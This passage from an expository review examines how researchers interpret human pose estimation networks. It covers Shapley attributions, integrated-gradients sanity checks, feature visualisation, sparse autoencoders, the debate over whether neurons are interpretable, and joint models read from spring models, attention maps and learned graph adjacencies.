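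$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S^R\cup\{j\}) - v(S^R)\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of keypoints and $S^R$ is the set already visible when keypoint $j$ has its turn in order $R$.

Seventeen keypoints make 131,072 possible sets, too many to test. Qiu and colleagues therefore split the body into the head, two arms and two legs, and calculated values within each group and between groups. Within the left arm, the wrist itself accounted for 67.7 per cent of the accuracy of the wrist estimate, the elbow for 23.7 per cent and the shoulder for 8.7 per cent. They point out that this agrees with anatomy, but they had formed the groups partly from a list of which joints the skeleton connects, so some of the agreement between groups and anatomy was built in. For each leg, the other leg accounted for 16 to 18 per cent of the accuracy, which they explain by patches that covered both.

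They used the results to design a training method that covers one keypoint per group and leaves its neighbours visible. This raised HRNet's average precision from 74.5 to 75.5, while covering random areas raised it only to 74.9. The gain is useful, but it doesn't confirm the percentages, because training with single joints hidden might help regardless of what the network had relied on before.

A Shapley value also gives little information about how a network combines its evidence. Suppose a network locates a hidden wrist from the elbow and the shoulder. It might need both, need only one of them, no matter which, or get half of its accuracy from each. In all three cases, the elbow and the shoulder each have a Shapley value of one half. But covering the elbow alone would ruin the estimate in the first case, make no difference in the second and halve the accuracy in the third.

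### Correlated joints

To remove a joint, a program has to put something in its place, and the choice of replacement affects the result whenever joints are correlated. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, describe the choice as one between being true to the model and being true to the data, a distinction that Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) had set out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

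A method is true to the model if it fills in hidden inputs without regard to the visible ones. Only inputs that the model uses can then get credit, but many of the resulting combinations could never occur. Lee and colleagues showed this with a simple loan example that had two inputs, age and life stage, where age determines life stage. Kernel SHAP, the standard method, broke this rule in 31.8 per cent of the combinations it tried, such as a 35-year-old in the "older" stage. Their model depended only on age for possible applicants but behaved erratically for impossible ones. The more erratic they made it, the more often Kernel SHAP ranked life stage above age. This ranking was correct in the sense that the model did respond to life stage, but it did so only for impossible applicants.

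A method that is true to the data replaces the removed inputs with values that fit the remaining ones. It avoids most impossible cases but can credit inputs that the model ignores. In one of the 2020 examples, a model predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The method gave some of the credit to body mass index, which the model had never used, because body mass index is correlated with the other inputs. Lee and colleagues' method, RelShap, excludes combinations that break known rules, and in the loan example it always ranked age first.

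The joints of a body are correlated in the same way, since the forearm limits how far a wrist can be from its elbow. Suppose researchers want to know how much the ball thrower's elbow contributes to the estimate of her wrist. If they paste in an elbow from another picture, they may create a forearm 60 cm long and learn how the network handles impossible bodies. If they paint in an elbow that fits her visible shoulder and hand, it will be close to the real one, and the estimate will hardly change even if the network depends heavily on elbows. Both results are correct, but only the first is about what the network uses, while the second is about how much the elbow adds to what the rest of the picture shows. XPose's patches of noise are an example of the first approach. Like the paint over the thrower's ball, they add something unfamiliar to the picture, and the 23.7 per cent may include the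 network's reaction to that.

RelShap was designed for tabular data with explicit rules. Bone lengths would provide some rules for bodies, but nobody has a complete list of rules for which photographs of a person are possible.

### Objections to attribution maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained classifier with random numbers, layer by layer, and recalculated the maps. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible long after the network could no longer classify images, although the pattern of positive and negative contributions was scrambled.

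This is because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula depends on the picture and the baseline, not on the network's weights. In PoseIG, this factor is the photograph minus a blurred copy, so it is large at edges and small elsewhere. A PoseIG map would therefore tend to trace a person's outline even if the network had learned nothing.

He and colleagues ran the same check by randomising the 54 convolutional layers of a pose network, nine at a time. As the number of randomised layers rose from nine to 54, the foreground index fell from 1.375 to 0.884 and the diffusion index rose from 13.58 to 21.06. With every layer randomised, the person got slightly less credit per pixel than the picture as a whole, so the earlier concentration on the body came from the learned weights. This is good evidence against the claim that the maps ignore the network, but it doesn't show that they identify the right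 pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that even guided backpropagation passes a check of this kind on suitably designed tasks.

In their other check, they altered the pixels that the maps credited most. The error changed between 1.57 and 5.17 times as much as when they shuffled the same amounts of alteration randomly over the picture. The maps are therefore better than chance at finding pixels that matter. But shuffling also scatters the damage, and scattered dots probably do less harm than the solid patch a map produces. A harder comparison would use a patch of the same size placed on the joint itself, without any attribution method.

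Researchers have not settled on a baseline. A blurred image removes the bias against black clothes, but it gives little credit to large areas of even colour because they look much the same before and after blurring. Researchers also continue to propose new paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, uses a path that brings in the picture's dominant structures first. Different paths can divide the credit differently for the same network and photograph.

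The choice of score matters too. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Zaqy and Bent, 2026) studied networks that output a direction, such as where a person is looking. The last step of such a network keeps the direction of a vector and discards its length. In artificial images where one half affected only the length, ordinary maps assigned that half up to 72 per cent of the attribution, although it could not change the estimated direction. PoseIG avoids this problem by scoring the final coordinates. But Zaqy and Bent also show that any single score can miss pixels that move the estimate in other directions, as PoseIG's score does with sideways movements. When they accounted for all directions, deleting the highest-ranked tenth of pixels moved the gaze estimate by 6.50° instead of 4.52°.

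Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise a more general objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They proved that methods like integrated gradients and Shapley values can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves, such as whether it relies on a spurious feature. They found that running the model many times on altered inputs can work better when the question is clearly defined.

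### From a location to an explanation

An attribution map helps researchers decide which parts of an image to examine. If it attributes most of a wrist estimate to the background, they may find a problem there that an accuracy score would not have revealed. A map's neatness does not make it better evidence. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), one method's maps fitted tightly around the fingers and another's covered the whole hand. When the researchers hid everything outside the region marked by the tighter maps, the network's confidence fell by 97.4 per cent on average, so it had been using much more than the fingers.

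Even a correct map shows only which parts of the image the estimate depends on. If it highlights the thrower's forearm, the network could be using the forearm's length or its shading, so nobody could work out from the map how the estimate would change if her arm were shorter or the light flatter. The map therefore provides very little explanatory understanding.

In the knuckle case, the map highlighted the background, but the idea of the black strips came from people who knew how the training program cropped its pictures. Their idea is much more specific than the map because it predicts that a strip 15 pixels wide should move the estimate by about 15 pixels, and a strip 10 pixels wide by about 10. If that were true, it would explain how the network finds knuckles in such pictures and show that no one can learn anything about hands from its accuracy on them.

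## Finding the features the network has learned

To find out whether a network responds to a forearm's length, outline or shading, researchers look at single units inside it and try to name the feature each one responds to. Many researchers call these units neurons. In a convolutional layer, a unit is one filter together with the activations it produces across the image.

### Body parts in a pose network from 2014

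Li, Liu and Chan (2014), in *Heterogeneous Multi-task Learning for Human Pose Estimation with Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, looked for learned features in one of the first neural networks for human pose estimation. Its three convolutional layers fed two branches. One estimated the coordinates of eight upper-body joints, and the other predicted which of seven body parts appeared in each of 64 small windows.

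To see what a unit responded to, Li and colleagues found where its activation was highest for each training picture and traced that point back through the layers to a patch of pixels. They then averaged these patches across all the pictures. For some second-layer units, the average looked like a head, a neck, a shoulder or an arm. The third layer had separate units for left and right shoulders, and for heads in different positions. A few units matched no body part. One of these, whose average was two horizontal bands of colour, seemed to respond to windows and the tops of door frames. Li and colleagues suggested that it could help the network judge where a head is relative to the top of a door.

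An average patch is weak evidence for naming a unit after what the patch shows. If a unit responds to heads in most pictures and to lamps in the rest, its average patch would still look like a blurred head. It is also not very surprising that a network trained with body-part labels learned to detect body parts.

The pictures also do not show that the joint estimates depended on these units. Training on both tasks lowered the test error for joint coordinates from 0.284 to 0.131, which Li and colleagues credited to the features that part detection induced. But in another run they gave the coordinate task ten billion times as much weight as part detection. The part detectors then had an error of 0.693, which is $-\ln(1/2)$, the error of a detector that always outputs a probability of 50 per cent. The coordinate error was still only 0.163, so most of the improvement occurred without any working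 part detectors.

### Feature visualisation and the dog-head circuit

Researchers can also compute a picture that suits a unit instead of collecting patches. This is feature visualisation. A program starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the unit's activation $a(x)$, and changes the picture $x$ slightly in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x},$$

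where $\eta$ is a small step size. After many steps the picture may fill with curves, fur or eyes. Training adjusts the weights to suit the pictures, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. The method can separate things that usually occur together in photographs, such as a ball and the hand that holds it. However, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, warn that such pictures can be unrealistic or misleading, and that they don't show whether the feature affects the network's output.

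The best-known use of feature visualisation is on InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014 that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, many of them breeds of dog. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues named its units and also studied its circuits, which are groups of units together with the weights that connect them. Activity in one unit raises activity in another if the weight from the first to the second is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative.

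One circuit detects dogs' heads. Over several layers, one pathway of units responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right. Each pathway has positive weights to its own next stage and negative weights to the other pathway. A later unit has positive weights from both, so it responds to a dog's head facing either way.

A simplified version with made-up weights shows what this arrangement does. Let $L$ and $R$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

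$$L' = \max(0, L-R), \qquad R' = \max(0, R-L), \qquad H = L' + R'.$$

For a dog facing left, with $L = 5$ and $R = 1$, the final unit has $H = 4$. Its mirror image also gives $H = 4$, but a jumble of fur and snouts with $L = R = 3$ gives $H = 0$. A unit that added $L$ and $R$ would score 6 in all three cases, so its output could not be used to distinguish a head from a jumble.

The filters are small grids, so their weights also show the positions each unit takes its inputs from. For example, a unit that detects a head joined to a neck responds to a left-facing head only when the head is on the left side of the neck.

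A person can describe this algorithm in words: handle the two directions separately, let each suppress the other, then combine them. They can then use it to predict how the network should respond to a picture it has never processed, such as two half-faces pasted together. Pose networks need something comparable to tell a left wrist from a right one. The circuit is based on the weights the network actually computes with, so it is more than a plausible account of what the network might do. But it is only as accurate as the names given to its units, which come from visualisations and example pictures.

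### Why one unit can respond to several things

Researchers could not match some units in InceptionV1 to a single feature. The most famous of these responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used it to illustrate what had become the standard view, that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A circuit containing such units is hard to interpret, because a positive weight from the cat-and-car unit could relate to cats or to cars.

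The leading explanation was superposition. A layer with $n$ activations has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but it has many more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore store more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction. In the smallest example, two activations store three features:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

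If only the first feature is present, the layer contains $(1, 0)$. A later layer can estimate how strongly each feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction and adding the results. The estimates are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative ones to zero gives the right answer. If the first two features occur together, the layer contains $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the estimates are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But the first activation changes with all three features, so no single name describes it.

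### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller model that they train on the activations of the network they want to study. Stevens and colleagues applied one to vision transformers, which have 768 activations for each patch of the image. Let $x$ be that list of 768 numbers. The encoder converts it into a longer list, $f$, with 24,576 entries:

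$$f = \max\big(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

The decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the entries:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the network's activations, and the entry gives the strength of that direction in this patch. Training sets all the weights and the offsets $b$ by minimising

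$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is large if the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The second term penalizes nonzero entries, with a strength set by $\lambda$, so most entries are zero for any one patch. Researchers then look at the patches for which an entry is largest and try to name what it represents. A probe is a small model trained to read out one quantity that researchers choose in advance. An autoencoder doesn't require that choice, so it could find a depth cue that nobody had thought of.

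The penalty on the entries also distorts them. Suppose a patch contains one feature with true strength $a$, and its direction has length 1. The loss for an entry $f$ is then $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 3 gets an entry of 2.5 and a feature of strength 0.4 gets an entry of zero. A slight darkening towards the cuff of a sleeve could therefore disappear even if the network used it to decide which end of the forearm is nearer.

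Such losses can be serious. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with a reconstruction from the best autoencoders of the time usually made the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

Stevens and colleagues wanted to test their names for features, so they changed entries and recorded what the network did. They encode the activations and keep the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. They then change one entry, rebuild the activations and add the error back. If $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to entry $i$, and $f_i'$ is its new value, the result is

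$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i .$$

Everything else cancels, so the edit moves the activations along only one direction and avoids the damage that Bushnaq described. For the same reason, a successful edit supports one feature on the list and provides no evidence about the other 24,575.

One test used CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. A classifier working from CLIP's activations identified a bird as a blue jay, and the most prominent entry on its wing seemed to stand for blue feathers. When the researchers reduced that entry, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Another test used DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, with an extra layer that labelled each patch of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" entry in every patch changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" but left the other labels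 more or less the same.

These edits are much better evidence than a gallery of pictures, because each feature's name led to a specific expectation about the output. But the images were selected, and finding suitable features still took manual searching. A success rate over many birds would be more convincing, especially if it were compared with the rate for edits of the same size in random directions.

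The same work shows how easy it is to misname an entry. CLIP had one that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The researchers looked for a counterpart in DINOv2 and found an entry that also responded to their Brazilian pictures, but the ordinary photographs that activated it most strongly were of lamps.

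CLIP and DINOv2 contain features for many things that appear in photographs of people, though neither was built to locate joints. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found an entry for bodies in CLIP by looking for one whose activity resembled that of a body-selective area of the human brain. They did not edit the entry, so the resemblance doesn't show what CLIP uses it for. Editing an entry for forearm length in a pose network could test whether the network's depth estimates follow the foreshortening equation.

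### Features that come from the method

Autoencoders also find interpretable features in transformers whose weights are random, possibly because the input already combines many parts that each occur rarely, and random layers largely preserve this structure. Some features of trained networks clearly come from training, but common summary scores for autoencoders often don't distinguish them from the rest. Anyone who finds an "elbow" feature in a pose network should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with attribution maps.

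Body pose raises a further difficulty, because angles and lengths vary continuously while an autoencoder produces a list of separate items. Imagine that a network stores the direction of a forearm in the image as two activations, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. An autoencoder could describe every direction with four items, for right, up, left and down. A forearm at 45° would then need "right" and "up" at 0.71 each, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. With an extra item for 45°, the penalty would be only $\lambda$. Splitting one angle into more and more items therefore lowers the loss, for as long as the list has room. Someone reading the list might conclude that the network has a separate feature for "forearm pointing up and to the right", when it only stores an angle.

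If forearms point in all directions equally often, items at 0°, 45° and 90° are no better than items at 10°, 55° and 100°, so two runs could produce different lists with the same loss. In practice, autoencoders that start from different random weights do produce partly different lists from the same activations.

A longer list doesn't always help. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that each item in an autoencoder of this kind is active on one side of a flat boundary. The cases in which several chosen items are all active therefore form a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. They prove that no such combination can isolate a concept if other cases lie between its examples.

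Suppose, for example, that a network stores the horizontal and vertical extent of a forearm in the image, and the forearm is 26 cm long. Forearms parallel to the image lie on a circle of radius 26, and a forearm pointing straight at the camera lies at the centre. Any convex region that contains the whole circle also contains the centre. Therefore, no set of items that are active together could represent "parallel to the image", even though the idea is simple and the network has all the information it needs.

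### Are neurons mixed after all?

Autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this had been a mistake, including in his own work on InceptionV1. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Part of Cammarata's argument is about the original evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he thinks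 the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. That should be easy to test with drawings of a plain V, and with images of cats and cars with the V edited out.

He also trained new versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, and he blames the architecture, along with weak tools. In versions with newer design features but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. The neurons in smaller versions didn't combine unrelated things either, but they were broader. A smaller version might have one neuron for all cars where a larger version had several for different kinds. This is good evidence that an accurate image classifier can have neurons that are easy to interpret. It is less informative about a pose network already trained with a different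 architecture on a different task.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. These estimates depend heavily on what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He treats this as one job with an offshoot. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that the inputs that activate a neuron always form some set, and that whether the set looks mixed depends on the words people have for it.

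In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

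This shows that a neuron can have a clear role even if it fires on unrelated inputs. The older observation still holds, since the "John" neuron does fire on such inputs. A pose network might have a unit that responds to both bent sleeves and bent drainpipes, and raises the elbow score in both cases. The unit responds to a mixture of things, but its output has an obvious meaning. Someone who knew its inputs and its output could predict that a drainpipe behind the thrower might pull the estimate of her elbow towards it.

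Cammarata's colleagues tested his view more systematically on another language model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations among the neurons they studied, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because even a vague description rules out most random text. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to simulate what a neuron does when it is strongly active, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching it off. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

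Critics doubt that this makes whole models understandable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 language models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear name, nobody could hold the explanation in mind. The study didn't test the 90 per cent estimate. In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the leading models' inner workings.

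The two sides may partly be describing different places in a network. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, and the neurons are inside the layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks the residual stream stores features in superposition but the neurons typically don't, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Stevens and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, a researcher studying a pose-estimation transformer could read its neurons directly and still need an autoencoder, or something like it, for the residual stream.

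Almost all the new measurements are on language models. The main exception is Cammarata's retrained classifiers, which only have to name the object in a picture. A pose network has to preserve exact positions and angles, which are the hardest things to describe in terms of separate features.

### What a list of features leaves out

Features with the same label can do different things. A study in the Transformer Circuits Thread asked a language model for the colour of grass and found several features that responded to the word "green" and to contexts about green. Two of them responded most strongly to similar text and made similar words more likely in the output, but features this similar can still affect the model's behaviour differently. A pose network might likewise have two features that both seem to represent the left elbow, only one of which affects the estimate of the left wrist.

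Names also leave out how the features combine. The dog-head circuit has units for left-facing heads, right-facing heads and heads in general. A network that only added up the evidence for both directions could have units with the same three names, yet it would accept the jumble of fur and snouts that the actual circuit rejects. The actual circuit has negative weights between the two pathways, which no list of features would include. Similarly, someone could find features for the thrower's shoulder, elbow and wrist without learning how the network places her wrist when it is hidden.

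## Recovering the joint model: how one body part constrains another

A network that can locate a hidden wrist must contain a joint model, an explicit or implicit account of how the position of one body part constrains the others. The hand-built models that came before neural networks stated these constraints explicitly, so they help show what a description of a modern network would have to include.

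### Body models that anyone can read

The standard written model was the pictorial structure, which treats the body as a set of parts connected by springs. A program gives every possible pose a score:

$$S(p_1,\dots,p_n) = \sum_i \phi_i(p_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in E} \psi_{ij}(p_i, p_j).$$

The first sum is the part evidence, where $\phi_i(p_i)$ measures how much the photograph at position $p_i$ looks like part *i*. The second sum contains the pairwise terms, where $\psi_{ij}$ measures how well the positions of parts *i* and *j* fit together and $E$ is the set of pairs that have a spring. The program outputs the pose with the highest score.

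Suppose the ball thrower's elbow is plainly visible, and the spring is at rest when the wrist is 40 pixels to the right of the elbow. A wrist at distance $d$ incurs a penalty of $(d-40)^2/(2\cdot 10^2)$. A lamp 80 pixels away looks like a hand and scores 9 on appearance, while the real wrist, 45 pixels away, scores only 6. Subtracting the penalties of 8 and about 0.1 leaves 1 for the lamp and 5.9 for the wrist, so the program picks the wrist.

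The springs usually form a tree, with no loops. With 17 parts and a grid of 3,072 cells, there are about $10^{59}$ possible poses. In a tree, the program can start at the tips of the limbs. For each elbow position it finds the best wrist position and stores the score, then does the same for each shoulder position, and so on. This takes about 150 million comparisons and still finds the best pose. But a tree has no spring between the left and right ankles, so if one leg is much easier to see than the other, the program can place both ankles on that leg with little penalty to the score.

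A fixed spring is also a crude description of a forearm, which can point in almost any direction. In *Articulated Pose Estimation by a Graphical Model with Image Dependent Pairwise Relations*, Chen and Yuille (2014) used the fact that a picture of an elbow often shows where the forearm goes. Their network used a small image patch to estimate both which joint the patch contained and where the neighbouring joints probably lay, so the expected position of the wrist changed from photograph to photograph. This model clearly outperformed earlier ones on two standard tests, but part of its information about the body was now in the weights of a network.

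Tompson, Jain and colleagues (2014), in *Joint Training of a Convolutional Network and a Graphical Model*, trained a network and a written model together. The network alone produced heatmaps with many false peaks, such as a face unusually far from its shoulder. They therefore added a second stage that learned, for every pair of joints, a map of where one tends to lie relative to the other. The corrected heatmap for joint $A$ is

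$$\bar{p}_A = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{v}\left(p_{A|v} * p_v + b_{v\to A}\right).$$

Here $p_v$ is the network's heatmap for joint $v$, and $p_{A|v}$ is the learned map. The asterisk stands for convolution, which lays a copy of the map over every place where $v$ might be, weights each copy by the score there, and adds the copies. The sum is a prediction of $A$ from $v$. The program multiplies the predictions from all joints, including $A$ itself, whose prediction is its own heatmap. $Z$ rescales the product, and $b_{v\to A}$ is a small constant.

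Suppose the face heatmap has a score of 0.8 at a round lamp and 0.6 at the thrower's face. The prediction from her shoulder is 0 at the lamp and 0.5 at her face, and the constant added to it is 0.05. The products are $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$ and $0.6 \times 0.55 = 0.33$, so the face now has the higher score. If the network had missed the shoulder, the prediction from it would be 0 everywhere, which would set the whole face heatmap to 0 without the constant.

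A person can understand one of these maps by looking at it. Tompson and colleagues trained one version on FLIC, about 5,000 frames from Hollywood films in which most actors face the camera. Its map for face and shoulder therefore put the right shoulder below the face and always to the same side. A reader can predict from the map, without running the program, that it will favor the wrong side when someone has their back to the camera. The maps also show which joints are unconnected, because a uniform map multiplies every location by the same number and so doesn't move the peak.

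The second stage raised the detection rate by 8 to 12 per cent when the test allowed large errors, but made little difference when it allowed only small ones, as one would expect from a stage that removes impossible poses but doesn't refine good ones. Training both stages together added another 4 to 5 per cent, but made the maps harder to interpret, because they started as records of how far apart joints were in the training pictures and were then changed in whatever way reduced the loss. The first stage also took in windows up to 128 pixels wide, which could include neighbouring joints, so it may have contained information about bodies that the maps don't show.

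### How the joint model became hidden

A heatmap has only one score per location. *Structured Feature Learning for Pose Estimation*, by Chu, Ouyang and colleagues, pointed out that this leaves out much that would help to find the next joint, such as the direction of the forearm or whether a sleeve covers it. They gave each joint 128 feature maps and passed information between neighbouring joints through these instead of heatmaps. For example, one lower-arm feature responded to bare forearms pointing down. The network shifted this response towards the elbow and added it to the elbow features that usually occur with such forearms.

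On FLIC, this raised the share of correctly placed limbs by 18 per cent compared with learning each joint's features separately. But a connection between two joints could now involve $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ small filters instead of one map. To work out how an elbow's position affects where the network places the wrist, someone would have to know what all these features represent and how the filters combine them.

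Many later heatmap networks have no separate component that relates one joint to another, so a reader can't look up which joints affect each other, how strongly, or what arrangement of them the network favours. But information about other joints is still valuable. *Human Pose Estimation with Iterative Error Feedback* (Carreira, Fragkiadaki and colleagues, 2015) describes a network that starts from a typical pose and corrects it in several steps. At each step it receives the photograph and a heatmap for each joint that peaks at the current estimate.

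They tested how much these extra heatmaps help to locate the left knee, counting an estimate as correct if its error was less than half the length of the head. A network that estimated all joints in a single step was correct 64.6 per cent of the time. Repeated correction with only the knee's own heatmap raised this to 69.2 per cent. Adding the left hip's heatmap raised it to 72.8 per cent, and adding those of all the other joints raised it to 73.8 per cent. The hip therefore provided most of the benefit of adding other joints. Because each network was trained separately, the results show which joints are informative, but not how much the full network relies on the hip when it could use a dozen other joints instead.

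### Reading relations from attention

TransPose's table of attention shares seems to make the joint model visible again. To find what an estimate depends on, Yang and colleagues took a keypoint's predicted location and marked every location that supplied more than a certain share of its attention in the last layer. In one photograph, where a dog hides a person's left ankle, the marked areas were around the ankle itself, on the left thigh and at the joints of the right leg.

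They also compared two versions of TransPose with different convolutional layers at the start. On two example photographs, both versions put the keypoints in exactly the same places, but their attention maps differed. For wrists, elbows, knees and ankles, the first version drew mainly on the area near the joint, while the second also drew on joints on the opposite side of the body. Both maps used the same cutoff, but it was stricter for the second version, which divides its attention among 3,072 locations rather than 768. The cutoff was about 2.3 times an equal share of attention in the second version and 0.6 times in the first. The second version's maps were still more spread out, so the cutoff can't explain the difference. If the maps are a good guide, two networks can put every joint in a photograph in the same place and still have different joint models.

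Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that the maps are a good guide. Let $x_j$ be the activations at location *j* before the last attention layer. Leaving out some details, the layer computes

$$z_i = x_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad v_j = W_v^{\top} x_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention share and $v_j$ the value at *j*. They assume that the rest of the network is roughly linear, so that the heatmap scores at *i* are $h_i \approx W_f z_i + b$. For any other location *j*, the effect of a small change is then

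$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j} \approx A_{ij}\,W_f W_v^{\top}.$$

The published formula has an additional $W_f$ that strictly belongs only when $j = i$. Since $W_f W_v^{\top}$ is the same everywhere, doubling the share doubles the effect.

This derivation treats the shares as fixed, but they depend on the activations too. A change at the elbow also changes the elbow's key, and with it the share that the wrist location takes from the elbow. Allowing for this adds a second term,

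$$A_{ij}\,W_f\,(v_j - \bar{v}_i)\,\frac{\partial s_{ij}}{\partial x_j},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score from which the layer computes the share, and $\bar{v}_i$ is the weighted average of all the values. This term varies from one location to another even when the shares are equal, so the effect is no longer simply proportional to the share. It still contains the factor $A_{ij}$, so a location with a share near zero has little effect through this layer. A very low share is therefore better evidence than a high one.

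The contribution of a location also depends on its value. Suppose the elbow has a share of 0.02 and a value that would raise the wrist score by 5, while a patch of wall has a share of 0.10 and a value that would raise it by 0.2. The elbow contributes 0.10 and the wall 0.02, but the wall is brighter on the attention map. Earlier layers can also move information between locations, so the last layer's activations at the hip may contain information from the ankle.

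Another of Yang and colleagues' results raises doubts about what kind of relation the attention layers use. Attention alone doesn't take account of position, so shuffling the locations shuffles the output but doesn't otherwise change it. Engineers therefore usually add a code for each position. Without that code, the layers can apply a rule like "the wrist is 40 pixels from the elbow" only if the convolutional features already contain the positions. Yet leaving out the code lowered average precision only from 71.7 to 70.4. Either the convolutional features carried positions, or exact distances between joints contributed little to the network's accuracy.

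### Reading relations from a learned graph

Networks that lift image keypoints into space can work with joints directly, without going through image locations. Banik, Mendoza García and Knoll (2021), in *3D Human Pose Regression using Graph Convolutional Network*, present one called PoseGraphNet. Each of its layers computes new activations for a joint from a weighted sum over all the joints:

$$H' = \sigma\left(\sum_{g} \tilde{A}^{g} H W^{g}\right).$$

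The rows of $H$ hold the activations of the joints, $W^g$ transforms them, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of an adjacency matrix $\tilde{A}^g$ is the weight of one joint in the sum for another. The three such matrices were originally for the joint itself, its neighbour closer to the pelvis (the parent) and its neighbour further away (the child).

In many graph networks, the skeleton determines the adjacency matrices, with zeros for pairs of joints that no bone connects. PoseGraphNet learns these matrices instead, as did HOPE-Net, an earlier network for hands holding objects. *HOPE-Net* (2020) notes that a learned matrix is more like an "affinity" matrix than strictly an adjacency matrix. In PoseGraphNet's "child" matrix, the weight between the two feet was 0.62, although no bone joins them. It was 0.21 between the right shoulder and right hip, and 0.11 between the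 wrists. Banik and colleagues find the difference between feet and wrists intuitive because hands move more independently of each other than legs do.

The explanation is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence of how the network estimates a foot. They come from one of three matrices, and a large weight there has little effect if the matching $W^g$ is small. They also don't show what one foot's position implies about the other's, such as whether a foot in front suggests that the other is behind. PoseGraphNet has eight such layers, so information can pass from one wrist to the other through the elbows and shoulders even where the direct weight is low. The matrices are the same for every picture, so they can't show whether the network relies on one foot more when the other is hidden.

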